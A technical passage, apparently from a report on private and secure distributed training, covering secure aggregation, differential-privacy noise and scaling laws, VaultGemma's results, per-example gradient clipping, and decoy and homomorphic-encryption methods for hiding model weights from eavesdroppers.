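| The coordinator | 0 | 16 | No limit |
| The first site only, as in Opacus | 16 at that site, 0 at the others | 16 | 1.2 at that site, no limit elsewhere |
| Every site, in full | 16 | 64 | 1.2 |
| Every site, a quarter each | 4 | 16 | 2.5 if the masks fail |

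A record in the sum has an ε of 1.2 when the variance is 16, and 0.6 when it is 64. Because ρ adds up across exchanges, small differences in ε grow over a run. After 100 exchanges, an ε of 1.2 becomes 15, and an ε of 2.5 becomes 36. Random sampling lowers all these figures, but the protection is always much weaker against someone who sees the unmasked updates than against someone who sees only the sum.

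For a company that already encrypts its links, the second option adds protection in case the encryption fails. OpenDP's *The Local Model* notes that noise added at the source protects data even if someone intercepts it on the way. The noise still protects data that an attacker intercepted years ago and decrypted only now, by breaking the key exchange. Shares of noise under pairwise masks give weaker protection, because the same break would probably remove the masks as well.

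### Noise that fits under the masks

The third option is technically difficult because the masks of secure aggregation require integers, while Gaussian noise consists of real numbers. If each site added Gaussian noise and then rounded, the coordinator would get a sum of rounded numbers. That sum can't be computed from the sum of the unrounded numbers, so a privacy proof for the unrounded sum would not apply to it.

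In *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021) solve this by rounding first and then adding integer noise. Each participant clips its vector to length c, divides it by a step size γ, and applies a random rotation known to everyone. The rotation spreads the vector's length evenly over its entries, so that no single entry is likely to wrap around. The participant then randomly rounds each entry up or down to an integer. For example, 42.3 becomes 43 with a probability of 30 percent and 42 otherwise, so the average remains 42.3.

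Rounding can make the vector longer, which would require more noise, so the participant repeats the rounding until the length is acceptable. It then adds noise from the discrete Gaussian distribution, which gives each integer a probability proportional to the height of a bell curve at that point. It reduces the noisy vector modulo m and submits the result to secure aggregation. The coordinator gets the sum, reverses the rotation and multiplies by γ.

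If each of n participants adds noise of variance σ², the sum has a variance of nσ² and a privacy parameter of about c/(√n·σ). This parameter belongs to a related definition, concentrated differential privacy, and converts to an ordinary ε and δ. The proof had to account for the fact that the sum of two discrete Gaussians is not exactly a discrete Gaussian. When each has a variance of 3, the probability of any outcome differs from that of an exact discrete Gaussian by no more than about one part in a trillion.

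In tests on small models, 16 or fewer bits per entry were enough to nearly match the accuracy of ordinary noise added centrally. Larger models need more bits because the theory requires a modulus that grows with the square root of the number of entries. A model with 10,000 times as many weights needs about seven more bits per weight.

Kairouz and colleagues designed this for phones, where each phone belongs to one person and the clipping applies to the phone's whole update. Data centers that want to protect single sequences would clip each sequence's gradient before summing, and exchange the sums at every step. If a site takes many local steps between exchanges, its update is no longer a sum of clipped gradients, and under the standard argument, other sites' noise doesn't count toward protecting its records. The site would have to add the full noise itself, or clip its whole update and accept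 its whole dataset as the unit of privacy.

The guarantee also depends on every site's share of the noise arriving. If one of the four sites drops out, the variance in the sum falls from 16 to 12 and the ε for that exchange rises from 1.2 to 1.4. If the coordinator proceeds with a single contributor, as Decoupled DiLoCo's can, the variance falls to 4. Colluding sites can also subtract their own shares, so Sedimo and colleagues have every participant add extra noise to compensate. An outside eavesdropper can't subtract any shares because it doesn't know them.

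### Why the noise does not hide the weights

Suppose the three sites in the earlier example, whose two weights start at (5, 4), now add noise that comes to (1.5, −0.6) in the first step and (−0.9, 0.3) in the second. For brevity, the second step's gradients stay the same as before, although in reality the noise would change them slightly.

| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| First sum | (6, 3) | (7.5, 2.4) |
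| Weights after step 1 | (4.8, 3.9) | (4.75, 3.92) |
| Second sum | (−3, 6) | (−3.9, 6.3) |
| Weights after step 2 | (4.9, 3.7) | (4.88, 3.71) |

The sites trained on the noisy sums, so their weights are (4.88, 3.71), not those in the middle column. An eavesdropper who reads those sums gets the same weights. The noise slightly changed the owner's model, but the eavesdropper's copy still matches it.

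More noise doesn't help, because an aggregate noisy enough to be worthless to a thief also produces a worthless model for the owner. The noise that DP-FTRL cancels in later steps doesn't help either, because it cancels in the thief's copy at the same time.

Differential privacy is meant to let strangers have the result, so none of this is a flaw in it. Abadi and colleagues assume an adversary who knows exactly how the training works and has the model's parameters. *How to DP-fy ML* explains that the usual analysis of DP-SGD treats the entire sequence of noisy gradients as the published output. The proof therefore assumes that the adversary has everything needed to rebuild the weights at every step. Google published VaultGemma's weights for anyone to download, which was safe for the training sequences within the limits of the guarantee, but a company with a secret model wants to keep outsiders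 from getting its weights.

In Yuan and colleagues' design, every machine starts each round by sending its current model to its neighbors, and each neighbor returns noisy gradients computed on that model. An eavesdropper on an unencrypted link would have trouble recovering a training record but could copy the model directly from the traffic.

### Noise that the receiver can subtract

A site could hide its weights with noise that the coordinator subtracts before training continues, using a random seed the two share. Noise that only the holder of a secret can remove is a mask, so adding it is a form of encryption, and it provides no differential privacy against anyone who has the seed. Kairouz and colleagues criticize earlier proposals in which all participants drew their privacy noise from one shared seed, because a single curious participant could then undo the protection.

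Gaussian noise is also a poor mask because it averages out over many messages. Suppose an entry of the update is 3 at every step, and the site hides it with fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100. One message reveals almost nothing. But over 10,000 steps the true entries add up to 30,000, while the noise adds up to about 10,000 in either direction, so an eavesdropper who sums the messages can tell which way the weight moved and roughly how far. A uniform mask modulo R doesn't average out, however many messages the eavesdropper collects.

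Some methods combine both kinds of noise. *The Privacy Power of Correlated Noise in Decentralized Learning* (2024) introduces DECOR, in which sites without a coordinator average their models with their neighbors'. To its model, site i adds

uᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ,  where vᵢⱼ = −vⱼᵢ

Each v is noise generated from a secret that two neighbors share, and the v terms cancel when the models are averaged, like pairwise masks. The u is independent noise that remains in the average and protects the records that went into it. *Optimizing Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning with Generalized Correlated Noise* (2025) extends the idea to noise correlated across the whole network, not only between neighbors.

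Both papers consider an outside eavesdropper and aim to protect the data. If all the sites exchange models with one another, an eavesdropper can average every message, and the v terms then cancel, as CESAR's masks do. The result is the model that the sites continue from, with only the u noise in it.

### An eavesdropper who reads only one site's uploads

Stealing the model is harder without the aggregate. Long-distance cables usually carry each direction of traffic on a separate fiber, so a thief might tap only the fiber carrying site A's uploads. The thief learns nothing from those uploads if the site masks them, but gets an approximation of the model if the site only adds noise.

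Suppose each of the four sites adds noise of variance 16. The owner averages the four updates, so the noise in the average has a variance of 64/16 = 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The thief has to use A's update in place of the average, and its noise has a standard deviation of 4. The thief's copy therefore takes in twice as much noise as the owner's at each step.

The thief's errors also go uncorrected. When noise pushes the owner's weights off course, the sites compute their next gradients at those weights, and these gradients tend to reduce the error. The corrections that A sends are for errors in the owner's model, so the different errors in the thief's copy accumulate until the end of the run.

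A's data also differs from the other sites' data. If the four updates have equal lengths and are perpendicular, as updates nearly were in Decoupled DiLoCo, each one is 60 degrees from their average, so even without noise the thief's copy would follow the model only loosely. Still, the parts the sites' updates share add up from round to round, while the independent parts partly cancel. It's unclear how well the copy would work, but it might be a useful starting point for further training, so an owner shouldn't rely on the noise to make it worthless.

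If the coordinator adds the noise, a thief who reads every site's uploads but not the coordinator's replies also gets only an approximate copy of the model, because the uploads don't include the noise. Suppose the noise raises a weight by 2 and later gradients bring it back down. The thief's copy includes only the decrease, so that weight ends up 2 too low.

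## What the noise costs in accuracy and computing

Differential privacy makes a language model less accurate and increases the computing needed to train it. Both effects depend mostly on how far the owner can dilute the noise, usually by training on larger batches.

### Why larger batches dilute the noise

After DP-SGD divides the summed gradient by the batch size B, the noise on each coordinate has a standard deviation of σC/B, where σ is the noise multiplier and C is the clipping length. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure gradients in units of C and call σ/B the noise-batch ratio. If σ is 1, the ratio is 0.001 for a batch of a thousand examples and 0.000001 for a batch of a million. The average gradient shrinks much less as the batch grows, because the examples' gradients share a common component.

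Larger batches also weaken privacy because each record appears in more of them, so the owner needs a larger σ to keep the same ε. At first σ grows much more slowly than B, so σ/B keeps falling, but the gains fade once B reaches roughly N√(ε/T), where N is the number of records and T the number of steps. With 100 million records, ε = 1 and 58,000 steps, that is about 415,000 examples. Accepting a larger ε or collecting more records also stops helping eventually, unless the owner uses more computing power to train with larger batches too.

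### Scaling laws for private training

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training. Researchers fit it to many small runs and use it to plan a large one. Ordinary training should use about 20 tokens of text per weight, according to the best-known law.

McKenna and colleagues looked for the private equivalent. They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, in sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million weights. They tried 18 noise-batch ratios, from 1/64 down to about 1/8,000,000, as well as no noise. Each run lasted up to 128,000 steps, and they recorded the loss, a measure of prediction error, every 100 steps. To save computing, they always used real batches of 1,024 examples and set the noise directly. They then worked out which combinations of ε, number of records and batch size would require that much noise.

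Their main results come from interpolating between these measurements, but they also fitted a formula:

L = E + a/M^0.47 + b/D^0.12 + c·s^0.95·M^0.07

L is the loss, M the number of weights and D the number of training examples. E, a, b and c are constants. The first three terms have the same form as in ordinary scaling laws. The last term is the penalty for noise. In it, s follows an S-shaped curve that is close to 0 when there is little noise, reaches one half at a noise-batch ratio of about 0.0003, and approaches 1 when the model can hardly learn anything. The factor M^0.07 means that the same noise hurts larger models slightly more. McKenna and colleagues chose the S-curve because it fits the data, not for any theoretical reason.

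Noise greatly changes the best way to use a fixed amount of computing. With 10²² operations, the best model trained with noise has about 100 million weights, compared with 10 billion without it. The computing saved goes into larger batches and more steps, so for ε between 1 and 10 the model typically trains on 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per weight instead of 20.

Private training also reaches a point where more computing barely helps. For ε = 4, the estimates are:

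| Records | Operations at that point | Weights | Steps | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ | 19 million | 6,500 | 23,000 |
| 10 million | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 11,000 | 220,000 |
| 100 million | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 49,000 | 880,000 |

An owner who uses an ordinary scaling law to plan training with noise wastes most of the computing budget. McKenna and colleagues compared their recommended settings with a 335-million-weight model trained on batches of 1,295, which is close to what such a law would suggest. Their settings could match it with less than a hundredth of the computing. Weakening the privacy guarantee doesn't make the ordinary law suitable, because even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection, the best number of tokens per weight follows a pattern closer to the one at ε = 1 than to the one for training without noise.

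The weakest part of this work is the assumption that noise affects training only through the noise-batch ratio. In a check on the smallest model at a ratio of 1/32,768, real batches of 128 gave a final loss of 3.59, while batches of 8,192 gave 4.06. The researchers had expected larger batches to do at least as well and couldn't explain the result. But batches of 2,048 and 8,192 behaved almost alike, so the laws are probably more reliable for the large batches that private training needs.

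### VaultGemma, the largest public test

Google used a revised version of these laws to plan VaultGemma, the billion-weight model whose guarantee of ε ≤ 2 covers sequences of 1,024 tokens. According to the *VaultGemma* report, the run took 100,000 steps with an average batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614, which gives a noise-batch ratio of about 0.0000012. The final loss was within 1 percent of the prediction.

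The run processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per weight, in roughly four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. It took 3.2 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The same computing could train an ordinary model with about 50 billion weights, under the rule of 20 tokens per weight.

The δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ is large for a dataset of about 12.7 billion sequences. It is slightly more than one divided by the number of records, and the usual advice is to make it much smaller than that.

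Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of about the same size, and with the largest GPT-2, from 2019. Scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-e (easier science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| ARC-c (harder science questions) | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
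| PIQA (everyday physics) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

GPT-2's ARC-c score may be a misprint, since it is higher than Gemma 3's even though GPT-2 trails Gemma 3 by 20 points on the easier questions. VaultGemma's ARC-c score is barely better than guessing among four answers, and always answering "yes" would score about 62 percent on BoolQ. Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* says that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier, but this comparison doesn't account for the computing needed to train them.

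The gap is widest on trivia questions, as one would expect from the guarantee. If a fact appears in only one sequence, VaultGemma should answer questions about it almost as if it had never been trained on that sequence, but Google expects the model to be able to supply facts that appear in many sequences.

Later tests suggest that VaultGemma also does worse on facts it had a good chance to learn. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles, used software to split the articles into single claims, and checked each claim against the real Wikipedia article. On science topics, 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.4 percent for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1 percent for GPT-2. All the science articles dated from after 2020, so GPT-2 can't have trained on them,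 while VaultGemma probably did. Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but has twice as many weights, scored 50.3 percent.

In return, VaultGemma seems not to repeat its training text. Google took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. VaultGemma produced no exact copies and no copies with up to 10 percent of the text changed, while every ordinary Gemma model tested produced some. This fits the guarantee, which covers every possible attack, but adds little to it because a different prompt might still draw out a memorized passage.

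VaultGemma seems to have remained the largest model trained privately from scratch through 2026. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes it as the first such model with a billion weights, and Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their privately pretrained model in September. A company could have trained a larger one without announcing it. Google's later work includes private fine-tuning of Gemma models, which Sinha (2026) discussed in a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*.

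### Measuring every example's gradient

Ordinary training doesn't need a separate gradient for each example, because the chips can compute the total for a batch directly. DP-SGD must compute the length of each example's gradient before clipping it. Mulrooney, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory-Efficient Differentially Private Training with Gradient Random Projection* that storing all these gradients multiplies gradient memory by the batch size. In a model with 100 billion weights at 16 bits each, one example's gradient takes up 200 gigabytes.

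A method called ghost clipping avoids this by computing only the lengths. Take a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. For one example, let A hold the layer's inputs, with one row per token, and let G hold the error signals at its output. The gradient is AᵀG, and its squared length is

‖AᵀG‖² = sum of all entries of (AAᵀ) × (GGᵀ), multiplied entry by entry

AAᵀ and GGᵀ each have one row and one column per token, so their size doesn't depend on the number of weights. The software adds up each example's squared gradient lengths across all layers, scales down the loss of each example whose gradient is too long, and runs the backward pass again to get the sum of the clipped gradients. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) applied this approach to language models.

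Long texts are now the problem, because each of the two matrices has about a million entries for 1,024 tokens but 10 billion for 100,000. In *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026) estimate the gradient's length from about 32 random projections, so memory grows only in proportion to the text's length. In tests on a Llama model with a billion weights, this saved up to 40 percent of the memory and halved the computing for the largest layer. The estimates are sometimes wrong, so a gradient can still be slightly too long after clipping, but accounting for that barely changes the noise needed.

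*Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) notes that ghost clipping also assumes a gradient's squared length is the sum of separate contributions from each group of weights. This assumption fails when a model uses the same weights in its first and last layers, as VaultGemma does. Google's software instead computed the full gradients for four sequences at a time on each chip, which was possible because the whole model fit on each of the 2,048 chips.

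A model with 100 billion weights has to be split across many chips, and each chip holds only a slice of every example's gradient. To find the gradient's full length, the chips have to add up the squared lengths of their slices. Each chip sends only a single number per example, which creates almost no traffic, but the chips have to wait for one another. *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* (2022) avoids the wait by giving each chip its own limit on the length of its slice. With 16 chips and a limit of C/4 on each, the whole gradient can't be longer than C, because 16 × (C/4)² = C². But the chips may shrink their slices by different factors, which changes the gradient's direction.

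The same delay affects ordinary training when the pieces of a model are far apart. *Agora* (2026) describes a model trained over the internet without differential privacy, in which each group of layers clips its share of the batch's gradient separately. But if every site holds a full copy of the model, the chips only need to compare gradient lengths within a site, so clipping adds no traffic to the long-distance link.

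### Random batches and lost speed

The privacy calculation relies on random batches, but large training systems usually shuffle the data once and read it in order, because picking records at random from huge files is slow. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), which describes the software library Google used for VaultGemma, warns that this substitution invalidates the privacy guarantee.

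Random batches also vary in size, while the chips run best when every batch has the same shape. Google set a fixed size of 524,288 sequences, slightly above the average of 517,989, and filled the empty places with dummy examples. A batch typically differs from the average by only about 720 sequences, so it would almost never have exceeded the fixed size. The padding wasted less than 2 percent of the places. Several sites could sample this way without coordinating, since each can draw from its own records.

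Private training is slower than ordinary training, but newer software has narrowed the gap. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) cites older measurements in which one pass through the data took 10 to 30 times as long as in ordinary training. In the more recent JAX-Privacy tests, private training of transformers, the type of network behind language models, ran at 62 to 75 percent of the ordinary speed. Image networks ran at half the ordinary speed or less. These tests used a single consumer graphics card and models of up to about 100 million weights, so they don't include delays from splitting a model across chips.

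Mistakes in this software are hard to notice because a bug that reduces the noise makes the model train better. One check is to plant distinctive records in the data and test whether an attacker can tell which of them the model trained on. If the attacker succeeds more often than ε allows, the software or the privacy calculation has a bug.

### A rough calculation for 100 billion weights

Suppose an owner trains a model with 100 billion weights and a noise multiplier of 1. The noise on each coordinate is then about one clipping length, so by Pythagoras's theorem the whole noise vector is √100,000,000,000 ≈ 316,000 clipping lengths long.

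The size of the noise relative to the gradient depends on the privacy unit, because the software limits each unit's contribution to one clipping length. If the unit is a sequence and the batch has a million of them, the sum of their contributions can be up to a million clipping lengths long. If the unit is everything one user wrote, the same batch might contain text from 10,000 users, which would limit the sum to 10,000 clipping lengths. If the unit is a site's whole dataset, four sites can contribute at most four clipping lengths.

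| Privacy unit | Units in one step | Longest possible sum | Noise compared with that sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.3 times as long |
| One user's data | 10,000 | 10,000 | 32 times as long |
| One site's dataset | 4 | 4 | 79,000 times as long |

The comparison overstates the length of the summed gradient, which reaches the maximum only if all contributions point in exactly the same direction. A million perpendicular gradients, each one clipping length long, add up to a vector only 1,000 clipping lengths long. Real gradients fall somewhere in between.

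In another respect, comparing the lengths of the noise and the gradient makes the noise look much more harmful than it is. The noise is long because it has a component in each of 100 billion directions, but it is only about one clipping length in any single direction. Gradients are concentrated in relatively few directions, so they can stand out even when the noise vector is far longer. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) therefore compares how strongly the gradient and the noise can act on a layer's input. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, the noise is 10,000 clipping lengths long, but it stretches no input by a factor of more than about 200 in the same units. The paper emphasizes that training can still work when noise is the larger part of each update.

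The table also leaves out the number of steps. Useful gradients tend to add up over a run while noise partly cancels, but each step also loses some privacy. Random sampling keeps that loss small for individual sequences, but not for four sites that take part in every exchange. By the earlier formula for Gaussian noise, with δ = 0.00001, a noise multiplier of 1 gives each site an ε of about 650 after 1,000 exchanges, which is too high to provide any protection.

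Lowering ε to 8 would require a noise multiplier of about 22. If all four sites' updates pointed in exactly the same direction throughout the run, they would add up to 4,000 clipping lengths, against noise of about 700 in that direction, so the sites could learn it. But if the same total length were spread evenly over 33 directions, the noise would be as large as the signal in each, and a language model has to learn vastly more than 33 numbers. Protecting each of four sites as a whole is therefore infeasible for pretraining.

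### How far the evidence reaches

For guarantees that cover sequences, it is much less certain how much the noise would harm a model with 100 billion weights. The example's noise-batch ratio is 0.000001, about the same as VaultGemma's, but its model is 100 times as large, and three measures give different estimates of how much more harm the same noise would do. The noise vector would be 10 times as long. The measure that Wang and colleagues use would rise by a factor of about 3 if the layers were 10 times as wide. The formula that McKenna and colleagues fitted raises the noise penalty by a factor of only 1.4, but they fitted it to models less than a hundredth the size of this one.

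Training for a hundred thousand steps, each with a million sequences of 1,024 tokens, would take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, 190 times as many as VaultGemma took. That would still provide only about 1,000 tokens per weight, at the low end of the range that McKenna and colleagues recommend. Matching VaultGemma's 53,000 tokens per weight would take more than 3 × 10²⁷ operations and about 400 passes through its 13-trillion-token dataset.

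Google has trained a useful private model with a billion weights, and the scaling laws predicted its loss well. If those laws hold for larger models, which no published run has tested, an owner whose budget would ordinarily suit a model with 100 billion weights should train a private one 10 to 50 times smaller.

Large batches do have one advantage for training across sites, since the sites exchange updates less often. If 10,000 chips each performed 400 trillion useful operations per second, one step of the 100-billion-weight run would take about two and a half minutes. Sending a 200-gigabyte update at 198 gigabits per second takes 8 seconds, so the sites could exchange gradients at every step without leaving the chips idle for long.

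### Adding the noise only during fine-tuning

Many owners who want differential privacy avoid most of this burden by pretraining a model on public text without added noise and using DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on sensitive records. The model has already learned the language, so it has much less to learn during the noisy fine-tuning. Pretraining can also help with images. In the survey by Bao and Bindschaedler, the best private model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, reached 82.5 percent accuracy at ε = 8, while one that started from ordinary pretraining reached 96.7 percent at ε = 1.

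Fine-tuning can also change far fewer numbers. A common method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. If an owner trains 100 million numbers instead of 100 billion, the noise vector in the example shrinks from 316,000 clipping lengths to 10,000, and the update shrinks from 200 gigabytes to 200 megabytes, which is easy to send between sites.

Private fine-tuning has worked on larger models than private pretraining has. Google has used JAX-Privacy to fine-tune models with several billion weights on thousands of machines. Mulrooney and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion weights, which was large enough that the standard private method ran out of memory. Their method projects each example's gradient onto a smaller set of random directions before clipping it and adding noise.

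The noise still makes it harder for a model to learn new facts. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles written after its pretraining. On articles about AI, fine-tuning without noise raised the share of supported claims from 32.9 to 37.7 percent. With noise, the share rose only to 33.8 percent at ε = 16 and fell to 31.6 percent at ε = 8. The noise did little harm to what the model had learned in pretraining.

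When noise is added only during fine-tuning, the privacy guarantee covers only the records used in fine-tuning. The noise doesn't remove a private message that the model memorized during pretraining, and it doesn't protect pretraining updates that someone recorded on the link and later decrypts.

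## Hiding the trained weights from someone who watches the training

Neither secure aggregation nor privacy noise hides the trained weights from someone who watches the training. Some researchers have tried to hide them with methods ranging from decoy traffic to training on weights that stay encrypted throughout. The overhead ranges from a few percent to a factor of hundreds.

### Searching among decoys

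Xu and colleagues study a simple form of the problem, in which a learner looks for the lowest point of an unknown convex (bowl-shaped) function between 0 and 1. The learner can get information about the function only by submitting a position q and getting back the slope there. An eavesdropper sees every position but none of the slopes. In federated learning, the position corresponds to the weights the server sends out, and the slope to the gradient that comes back.

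If nobody is watching the queries, the learner's best strategy is to keep halving the interval that contains the lowest point. If the slope at 1/2 is negative, the lowest point is to the right, so the learner tries 3/4 next. Narrowing the interval to a width of ε takes log₂(1/ε) queries, so a width of 2⁻²⁰ takes 20. An eavesdropper who sees the queries can find the lowest point from where they converge.

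A private strategy must keep the eavesdropper's chance of getting within δ/2 of the lowest point at or below 1/L. In the worst-case version of this requirement, it is enough that every method of guessing fails this badly on at least one possible function. If 2ε ≤ δ ≤ 1/L and L is at least log₂(1/δ), the number of queries N that the learner needs satisfies

2L + log₂(δ/ε) − 2 ≤ N ≤ 2L + log₂(δ/ε)

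With L = 100, δ = 2⁻⁷ and ε = 2⁻²⁰, the search takes between 211 and 213 queries instead of 20. The protection adds at most about 2L queries, however precise the search is.

The learner queries pairs of positions, q and q + ε. If the slope is negative at the first and positive at the second, the lowest point lies between them. The learner checks 100 such pairs, spaced at least δ apart, and checks them all even after finding the right one, so the eavesdropper has 100 equally plausible candidates.

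Usually, though, none of the pairs contains the lowest point, and the learner finishes with an ordinary halving search that the eavesdropper can follow. The 100 pairs cover only 100 × 2⁻²⁰ of the interval, so if the lowest point is equally likely to be anywhere, the eavesdropper finds it about 9,999 times out of 10,000. The strategy still counts as private because the eavesdropper's method fails on the remaining functions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably the weakest kind of guarantee. They suggest that it suits criminal trials, where a prosecutor's inference should hold whatever the hidden facts are. A thief, however, can use a method that occasionally fails.

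The Bayesian version is more useful against theft. Here the function comes from a probability distribution that both sides know, and the limit of 1/L applies to the eavesdropper's average success. The bounds become

c₁·L·log₂(δ/ε) ≤ N ≤ L·log₂(δ/ε) + c₂·L + log₂(1/(δL))

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the distribution. This theorem needs a δ below 1/(28L), or smaller still for some distributions, so the earlier δ of 2⁻⁷ is too large. With δ = 2⁻¹², the main term for L = 100 and ε = 2⁻²⁰ is 800 queries, while the worst-case version needs at most 208. For a precision of 2⁻⁴⁰ the figures are 2,800 and 228.

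The overhead is now multiplicative because every decoy has to be a complete search. The learner picks 100 well-separated intervals that are equally likely to contain the lowest point, invents a false target in each of the 99 that don't contain it, and completes a search in all 100. By analogy, hiding one training run among 100 would take about 100 times as many queries.

Neither theorem covers the training of a language model. The proofs are for convex functions of one variable, and the worst-case result extends to functions that split into separate one-variable parts. Xu and colleagues leave the general case open. A language model has billions of weights that affect one another, and its loss is not convex.

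The assumption that the eavesdropper sees only the queries is just as limiting. Anyone who also saw the gradients would know at once which pair contained the lowest point, and a tap between a site and a coordinator may show both the weights going out and the gradients coming back. The theory fits an eavesdropper who taps only the fiber that carries the coordinator's broadcasts, but not a ring, where the sites send one another gradients and no queries.

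### Decoys for a hate-speech classifier

In *Controlling Federated Learning for Covertness*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2023) tried decoys on a real neural network. A server and 20 clients trained a small version of BERT to recognize toxic comments. The worry was that someone who stole the classifier could use it to train a generator of hate speech that the classifier would miss.

The server keeps two sets of weights, one real and one decoy, and sends the clients one of them in each of 45 rounds. Only about a third of the rounds need to improve the real model. The server tries to use rounds with many available clients for this and sends the decoy in the others. Jain and Krishnamurthy assume that the eavesdropper can sort the messages into two series but can't see the clients' replies, and therefore guesses that the longer series contains the real weights.

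| Toxic comments in the eavesdropper's own data | Eavesdropper's accuracy if the server doesn't hide | Eavesdropper's accuracy with decoys | Server's accuracy with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 81% |
| 10% of the data | 83% | 69% | 81% |

Half of the test comments were toxic, so 52 percent is barely better than chance. Hiding the weights lowered the server's accuracy by one to three points and nearly tripled the number of rounds.

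These results depend heavily on which series of weights the eavesdropper guesses is real. The eavesdropper has recorded the real weights as well as the decoy, and anyone who knew about the defense could choose the shorter series instead. Testing both on a representative sample of data would also show which is real. To prevent this, the server trains the decoy on the eavesdropper's own skewed data, so that the decoy does well when the eavesdropper tests it. This requires the server to know that data.

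This backfires if the eavesdropper's data is balanced. In another experiment with handwritten digits, the eavesdropper had a tenth as much data as one client, but with all ten digits equally represented. The eavesdropper reached 93 percent accuracy and the server 83, because the decoy had become a good model. With a language model, a thief could use ordinary text, which is plentiful, to check which set of weights predicts it better.

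In a follow-up, *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Incentivized Stochastic Covert Optimization*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024) let the server pay clients for their answers. The eavesdropper sees the payments, so the server can mislead it by paying generously for decoys. Jain and Krishnamurthy still assume that the eavesdropper cannot see the gradients.

The 2023 paper also suggests sending the final weights over a secure channel with much higher overhead. Encryption between data centers adds little enough overhead to use for the entire run.

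### Training on weights that stay encrypted

Homomorphic encryption can hide the model even from the sites that train it, if no site has the whole key. *Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Hosseini, Chen and Khisti, 2025) describes how to split a key this way.

With three sites again and arithmetic modulo 100, A, B and C choose the secret key parts 3, 5 and 4. The full key is their sum, 12, but nobody computes it. The sites agree on a public number, 7, and each publishes −7 times its own part. These add up to −84, or 16 modulo 100, so the public key is (16, 7). To encrypt a number m, a site picks a random factor u and sends the pair (m + 16u, 7u).

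| Site | Number | Random factor | Sends | Share for decryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | (35, 14) | 89 |
| B | 1 | 3 | (49, 21) | 15 |
| C | 2 | 4 | (66, 28) | 52 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | (50, 63) | 56 |

The coordinator adds the pairs and gets (50, 63). To decrypt this, each site multiplies 63 by its own key part and sends the result, which is the share in the last column. The coordinator adds 50 and 56 and gets 106, which is 6 modulo 100.

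In this toy version, anyone could work out A's key part from 63 and 89. The real scheme prevents that by adding small random errors at every step, and it scales up the message so rounding removes them. It also replaces the single numbers with polynomials with thousands of coefficients. Hosseini and colleagues add Shamir's secret sharing, so any k sites can decrypt even if the others are absent.

This version of secure aggregation still decrypts the sum in every round, so without link encryption it exposes the weights just as masking does.

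POSEIDON (Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues, 2021) doesn't decrypt anything during training. Each site can read its own data but has the weights only in encrypted form. It runs its data through the encrypted model to get an encrypted gradient. The sites add up these gradients and use the sum to update the encrypted weights. The encryption allows only addition and multiplication, so the sites have to replace the network's other functions with polynomial approximations. A ciphertext also allows only a limited number of successive multiplications before it must be refreshed, which takes a message from every site.

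Someone who taps every link learns neither the gradients nor the weights. More importantly, an intruder at a single site can't get the weights, because decrypting them requires every site's part of the key. Link encryption and HEAR don't protect the weights from such an intruder.

Hiding the weights this way makes training much slower. In POSEIDON's best-known test, ten parties trained a three-layer network on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in just under two hours. An ordinary laptop can train such a network without encryption in about a minute, so encryption made training roughly a hundred times slower, even for a model that is tiny by today's standards. RHODE, a later system from the same group, extended the method to recurrent networks, but encrypted training is still far from practical for models near the size of a modern language model.

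*Efficiently Achieving Secure Model Training and Secure Aggregation to Ensure Bidirectional Privacy-Preservation* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compares its method with three other schemes that use cryptography to protect both the gradients and the model. Its method ran almost as fast as unprotected training, while the other three took about 200 to over 1,000 times as long as it did to reach the same accuracy. Two of the three, TP-SMC and HybridAlpha, protect only the final version of the model and send every earlier version to the clients in plaintext. This does little to hide the trained weights from an eavesdropper, because the last round barely changes them.

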